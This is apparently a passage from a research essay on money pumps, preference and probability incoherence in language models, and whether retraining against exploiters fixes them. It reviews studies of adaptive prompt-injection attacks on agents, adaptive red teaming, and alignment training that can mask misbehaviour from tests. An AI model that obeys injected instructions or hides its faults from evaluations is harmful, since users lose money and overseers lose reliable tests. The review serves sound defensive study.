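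When a model updates faster than exploiters adapt, the exploiters take the lead. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher prices, then came back to collect them. Exploiters could similarly manipulate a model that retrains every five hours by feeding it harmless or generous deals until it had learned to classify them as trustworthy. Reacting isn't always a disadvantage for the model, though. In one standard setting, logistic regression with people who want a better score, both sides do better when the people lead.

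### Opponents who go round in circles

Some exploiters gain exactly what the assistant loses, and retraining against them may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that fits the gym. Let θ be the share of the assistant's scrutiny that goes to cycles of upgrades, with the rest going to hidden fees. Gyms use hidden fees whenever θ is at least one half, and cycles of upgrades otherwise. If each retraining puts all the scrutiny on the trick in the latest data, θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The best choice is one half, but a model that started there would move to 0 at the next retraining.

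Learning more gradually does not necessarily break the cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) considers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their options. It proves that players using a common family of learning rules keep returning close to where they started. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds such cycles in a large class of games that lack the convexity the earlier theory needed, which brings the result closer to neural networks. These results apply best to outright fraud, because a gym and a customer can both gain from an honest sale.

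A developer can reduce cycling by continuing to train against old tricks. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer's memory. In each round, a language model wrote a new program to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. When each new program had to defeat only the latest winner, many trios of programs formed cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Optimising against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

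The programs also became better at fighting human-written opponents they had never faced. By contrast, programs optimised against a single human-written opponent beat or tied with only 27.9% of such opponents on average. The language model's weights never changed, so this is evidence about the choice of training opponents, not about retrained models. Still, it suggests that a developer should keep records of old attacks even after they stop working. Hardt's result on growing pools is a reason to be more selective about keeping old models' ordinary answers.

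### Language models retrained against live attackers

Yang and colleagues then retrained a language-model agent for ten rounds against attacks that adapted to it. In each round, a search program looked for injections that still worked on the current agent, favouring those that took effect late. Reinforcement learning then penalised the agent heavily for obeying them. A separate reward for progress on the user's task kept the agent from becoming safe by giving up on it.

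When the attacks changed between retrainings, their success rate fell unevenly from 29.4% to 3.2%. When the researchers kept the attacks fixed, it fell much faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. But in the final comparison, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% of the time against the agent trained on changing ones. Fast progress against a fixed set of attacks can therefore be misleading. Even against the better agent, 8.1% and 12.4% of attacks succeeded in two further tests where the attacks adapted to it.

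In another run, the researchers froze the agent and let only the attacks improve, and their success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. This run is the closest to ordinary deployment, where the weights stay fixed for months while exploiters learn. The run where both sides changed had no such delay, and each round continued from the previous weights, so carry-over was probably high. A commercial developer has neither advantage when it starts again from a new base.

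Retraining does not always keep up with attackers, even without a delay. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defending model learned the latest examples almost perfectly. In rounds 8 to 12, it favoured the safe answer more than the original model did in each of the last 20 training pairs. Yet 57% to 65% of attacks in the final iterations succeeded, about the same as the 51% to 67% that succeeded against a defender that never changed. Each update lasted only about 12 training steps, so longer training might have helped.

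*CHASE* (2026) suggests that the success rate can also make a defence look worse than it is. Over three rounds of attack and defence, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its successful attacks became much less convincing, and their average score fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. On five kinds of attack kept out of training, a measure of how much harmful help the defender gave fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.115 after the third, with a smaller improvement each time. Likewise, a shopping assistant could accept more of the gyms' tricks after each release but lose less money overall, if only small tricks still worked.

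## Whether corrections produce general coherence or separate repairs

Suppose a gym gets a shopping assistant to accept a cycle of upgrades, and the developer penalises the assistant for it. The assistant may learn to refuse one trade in the cycle, or a whole family of similar trades. Or its preferences may become consistent, so that no cycle is left for anyone to find. The gym will find its next trick more easily if the assistant learned to refuse only one trade. The original trick fails in all three cases, so the developer can't tell which one happened by repeating it.

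### Breaking a cycle

The agent from the first money pump prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays 1 unit for each swap. Suppose training teaches it not to pay for C when it holds A. A trader can then no longer take its money indefinitely. But if the agent starts with C, it will still buy B and then A. Because it still prefers C to A, it will have paid 2 units for something it likes less than what it started with.

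Thornley's policy is a broader repair. Under it, an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent would buy B, then refuse A because it ranks A below the C it gave up. The policy also works for longer cycles and for goods that never appeared in training. But the agent has to remember its earlier choices. If a trader sells the agent B in one conversation and A in another, and the agent keeps no notes, it loses as before.

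To make the preferences themselves consistent, training has to reverse at least one ranking, and it matters which one. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, and the agent prefers B to D, C to D and D to A. Its preferences now form three cycles: one through A, B and C, one through A, B and D, and one through all four options.

| Ranking that training reverses | Cycles that remain |
|---|---|
| C over A | Three: A, B, D; A, B, C, D; and a new one, A, C, D |
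| B over C | One: A, B, D |
| A over B | None: the order is B, C, D, A |

Each reversal stops the pump through A, B and C, so a developer who has seen only that pump has no reason to choose the reversal that works best. The developer could remove that cycle and unknowingly create another.

Repairing cycles one at a time would also take a long time. Fifty gym memberships form 19,600 groups of three. An agent that chose between each pair of memberships by tossing a coin would have a cycle in about a quarter of those groups, or 4,900. Real models are far more consistent, but developers would still want each correction to generalize beyond the trades they have recorded.

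### Betting against fifteen models

Probabilities are easier to check than preferences, because logic determines which sets of probabilities fit together. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models to forecast how a share's price would move on the next trading day. They used 100 combinations of share and date, with 14 questions about each, and put every question in a separate conversation. They then treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

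profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1, and the bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit. If that profit is zero, the answers are coherent. Otherwise, it equals the smallest amount by which one would have to let each answer change to make them all coherent.

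In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return falling between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 to it falling between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 to the full range from −1 to 1, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sell a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the bettor keeps 0.0334/3, or about 0.011.

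The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every share would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

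GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned irrelevant details, such as having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. In some cases, incoherence rose by a factor of about ten. One of the largest increases came when the person claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Randomness explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical when Andrews and Sarkar asked five times. A bettor could therefore count on finding the same inconsistency again.

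When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently produce coherent answers when given the questions together. But an exploiter has no reason to ask them together, so a developer that tested coherence only within single conversations could conclude that it had corrected the model when it was still exploitable across several conversations.

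Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for whole sets of related answers, with the bettor's guaranteed profit as the penalty, but they did not train a model this way. They also found that more closely linked questions produced more incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same. A model trained on simple sets might therefore fail on more complicated ones.

### Training against simple bets

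*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* groups bets into levels by how many claims they combine, and predicts that training a model against bets up to one level will make it coherent on new examples at that level, but not at the next. A two-claim bet might use a claim and its opposite, or the same claim in two formats. A three-claim bet might use "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". To be coherent, a model that gives the first two of these a probability of 0.9 each must give the third at least 0.8.

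The prediction makes sense because claims can fit together in pairs and still conflict as a group. Suppose a model is certain that exactly one of gyms X and Y is open, that exactly one of Y and Z is open, and that exactly one of X and Z is open. Any two of these claims can be true together, so a bettor limited to two claims can't guarantee a profit. But all three can't be true, so a bettor who sells the model bets on all three at a price of 1 each collects 3 and pays out at most 2. Checking every possible combination is an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves it quickly in all cases. The paper concludes that any practical system can be coherent only up to some level.

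The first training experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four runs in each of two groups. The control group learned to answer factual questions. The penalised group trained on the same batches, with an added penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on two claims. On new claims, the median incoherence between a claim and its opposite was 0.331 in the control group and 0.003 in the penalised group.

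The results were mixed for bets at the next level. With the penalty, incoherence about conjunctions (claims of the form "A and B") stayed at the untrained model's level of about 0.07, as the paper had predicted. It rose to 0.118 in the control group, so the penalty may have prevented an increase. On chains such as the height comparison, incoherence was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.020 without it.

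Half the penalised runs became coherent but useless. Some gave every claim a probability of 0.5, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but largely unrelated to the truth. A shopping assistant could similarly avoid every money pump by never buying anything.

A second experiment added a penalty for departing from known facts, with ten runs in each of the main groups. Incoherence on the chains fell from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015, and the improvement appeared in all ten runs. This contradicts the prediction, since nobody had trained the model against bets on three claims. But the untrained model had very little incoherence of this kind. The paper attributes the improvement more to vocabulary than to logical pattern, because the chains used the same relations as the simpler bets.

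If preferences behave the same way, penalising a cycle of gym upgrades might make an assistant more consistent about gyms in general but not about phone contracts. The correction would probably still work after some rewording. With Phi-3.5, a model from another family, the penalty reduced median incoherence to almost zero for the wording of "not" used in training. With a new wording, median incoherence was 0.005, compared with 0.126 in the control group.

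In the control runs, training on facts alone raised incoherence on the chains from 0.0036 to 0.020, although the model became much better at answering factual questions. This suggests that a successor could lose some of its predecessor's coherence while learning something unrelated, even if it starts from the same weights.

### Choices between investments

None of these experiments tested what a model prefers. An agent can have perfectly coherent probabilities but circular preferences, and the reverse is also possible. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested preferences by having 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

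The models' choices rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster took groups of three portfolios in which a model's first two choices implied a third, and counted how often the model made the implied choice. The share ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use a money pump on a model whose choices cycle, but on these figures a pump based on risk and return alone would usually fail.

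The models did much worse at ignoring features that shouldn't matter. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, because the owner gets the same portfolio either way. They also removed the effect of position from the test for cycles by presenting each pair in both orders, but a seller doesn't have to present both. Money pumps often rely on small differences between similar offers, where order is most likely to affect the choice.

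Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing between those two. Buchanan and Foster scored this as

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means no change. The models' averages ran from 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, and in a single comparison a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed about fifteenfold. If an assistant was nearly indifferent between two memberships, a gym could add an obviously bad third one to make it switch, then remove it to make it switch back, and charge a fee each time.

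Buchanan and Foster also tried to install consistent preferences directly. They trained the smaller Llama model towards the utility function

V = μ − βR,

where μ is a portfolio's expected return, R is its average squared return and β sets how strongly the model should avoid risk. Nobody exploited the model during this training. On new choices, its attitude to risk closely matched the target, and it became almost indifferent between identical portfolios.

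Other measures depended on the target. With a β close to zero, the cycles disappeared and the score for ignoring a bad third option rose from 0.920 to 0.948. With a higher β, that score fell to 0.800, and the score for avoiding cycles fell from 0.994 to 0.958. So a developer can make preferences more consistent before anyone exploits them, but even a complete utility function for one kind of choice did not improve every measure.

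A model can also rank its options without cycles and still price them inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

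Suppose an assistant would pay $6 for a basic gym membership, $10 for a better one, and $5 to upgrade from the first to the second. The gym can sell it the basic membership and then the upgrade, collecting $11 for something the assistant values at $10. The assistant's ranking contains no cycle, so a correction that removed only cycles would not fix this.

### Teaching the answer or the reason

How far a correction spreads may depend on what the training examples have in common. The clearest evidence from a commercial developer comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to stop Claude misbehaving in fictional tests. They studied alignment training and did not test money pumps.

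Examples that only showed Claude behaving well in scenarios like the tests had little effect. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as telling Claude to be honest and reason carefully about its role, and removed those instructions before training. These answers more often explained why Claude was refusing, and the best set reduced bad behaviour to about 3%, compared with 15% for the simpler examples.

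But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "narrowly fix the symptom" and make the remaining problem harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals it. Training on the much smaller dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas led to better audit results. In that dataset, the user had to decide what to do, and Claude explained the considerations.

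The shopping assistant could be trained narrowly, on conversations in which it refuses circular upgrades. A broader dataset might have customers ask whether an offer for a car, a phone or a holiday would leave them better off, with answers that compare the final position with the starting one. Kutasov and colleagues' results make the broader dataset worth trying, but a model trained on it might be able to explain why circular trades waste money and still value morning classes differently from one offer to the next. Claudius, for example, went back to offering discounts soon after agreeing to end them.

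Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for some specific problems, such as a model's susceptibility to one jailbreak (a way of getting round its safety training). If the fault found in the gym is isolated, a narrow repair may be enough. A developer can find out whether it is only by testing the model on trades that differ from those in the training data.

### Coherence without exploiters

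Models may also become more coherent just by becoming more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models make pairwise choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When ranking gambles, larger models valued each one closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results.

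This account does not involve an exploiter. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values become more alike because developers pretrain them on overlapping data. Andrews and Sarkar found that coherence closely matches accuracy, which also fits an explanation based on general ability.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. It weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the list. For professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models before post-training, so they could not determine which stage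 of training had produced the preferences.

Some of the decline in cycles may reflect steadier answers and not a more consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues use a model of choice in which each outcome has an average value plus random variation:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ measures how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose an agent has a fixed underlying ranking of three equally spaced outcomes. If it chooses the better of two neighbours 70% of the time, its choices across the three pairs form a cycle about 15% of the time. If the variation shrinks until it chooses the better neighbour 90% of the time, cycles occur only 1.4% of the time, about a tenth as often, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

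In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that a model has one set of values. They repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but placed the choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another.

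An exploiter who can choose the task could take advantage of this. If an assistant values a membership at $10 when writing a report and $24.70 when writing a post, a trader can buy the membership from it during the report and sell it back during the post. Among the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that more capable models avoid the problem.

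Other measurements show that models can become more coherent in one respect and less in another. In Buchanan and Foster's data, the larger Llama and Qwen 3 models produced fewer cycles than the smaller ones, but a bad third option affected them more. The larger models' scores for ignoring that option were 0.763 for Llama and 0.322 for Qwen 3, compared with 0.920 and 0.644 for the smaller ones.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* measured how much a bettor could make by asking Qwen2.5 models the same question in two formats. The average profit was 0.151 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 with 3 billion and 0.064 with 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also gave nearly certain answers to almost everything, which can make a model look coherent within one format even if its certainty is unjustified.

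A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models did no better work when success at a task would bring about an outcome they had ranked high than when it would bring about one they had ranked low. Telling them directly how hard to try changed the quality of their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results described models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. A test for money pumps should therefore have the model make trades, not just state its preferences.

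Greater capability probably explains much of the decline in simple cycles. There is less reason to expect it to remove the effects of order, format, added options and context, all of which an exploiter can control. If exploitation improves coherence beyond what capability does, it most likely does so by reducing these effects.

### Comparing matched successors

Researchers can't tell from successive public models whether a newer one improved because its predecessors were exploited or because it is more capable, since newer models are usually more capable and their developers have also seen more of their predecessors' failures. A developer could separate the two by training two successors from the same base, with the same ordinary data and the same amount of computing. One would also train on records of gyms exploiting the old assistant, with a penalty for each bad trade. The other would also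 train on an equal number of conversations about the same memberships without any tricks, so that the first couldn't do better just because it had seen more conversations about gyms.

The developer would then test both models on money pumps that appeared in neither set of training data. Some should differ only in wording, while others should use different goods, longer cycles or trades spread over several conversations. The tests should also include good offers, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Repeating the comparison with a larger base model would show how well a more capable model does without the records.

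The acceptance rates below, in per cent, are invented to show how the explanations would differ.

| Offer | No records | Records produce a separate repair | Records produce general coherence | Larger base, no records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gym's original cycle | 40 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| The same cycle in new words | 40 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| A cycle of phone contracts | 40 | 38 | 6 | 15 |
| A cycle split between conversations | 40 | 39 | 7 | 15 |
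| A good upgrade | 90 | 88 | 90 | 92 |

If the records helped only with the gym's cycle, the developer would have repaired only that flaw. If they also helped with phone contracts and split cycles, and still did so with the larger base model, exploitation would be adding coherence beyond what capability provides. The records might instead help the smaller model but not the larger one, which would suggest that capability makes them unnecessary.

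The test would need about 350 independent unseen pumps for each successor to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The developer should also train each kind of successor several times, because in the first experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, some runs produced a useful model and others a useless one under the same penalty.

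The nearest precedent for the comparison is a later experiment in that paper, in which a third group of models was trained with the penalty for departing from known facts but without the bettor. The average profit from asking a question in two formats was 0.137 in this group, 0.116 in the control group and 0.041 when training included the bettor. Penalising exploitation therefore reduced this profit, which training on the facts alone did not do.

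In another experiment, a small network learned which bets were profitable without needing a list of the model's weaknesses. The share of its stakes on genuine opportunities rose from about half to 75%. A developer could use a similar network to look for pumps that haven't been tried in any gym.

These experiments used small models and probabilities, and the penalty reached the same model that had made the mistake. To test a late penalty, the developer would need to train another pair of successors, one on its own bad trades and the other on the same number of bad trades by a model released several months earlier. If the new base makes different mistakes from the old model, many of the older records will train it to refuse trades it would never have accepted.
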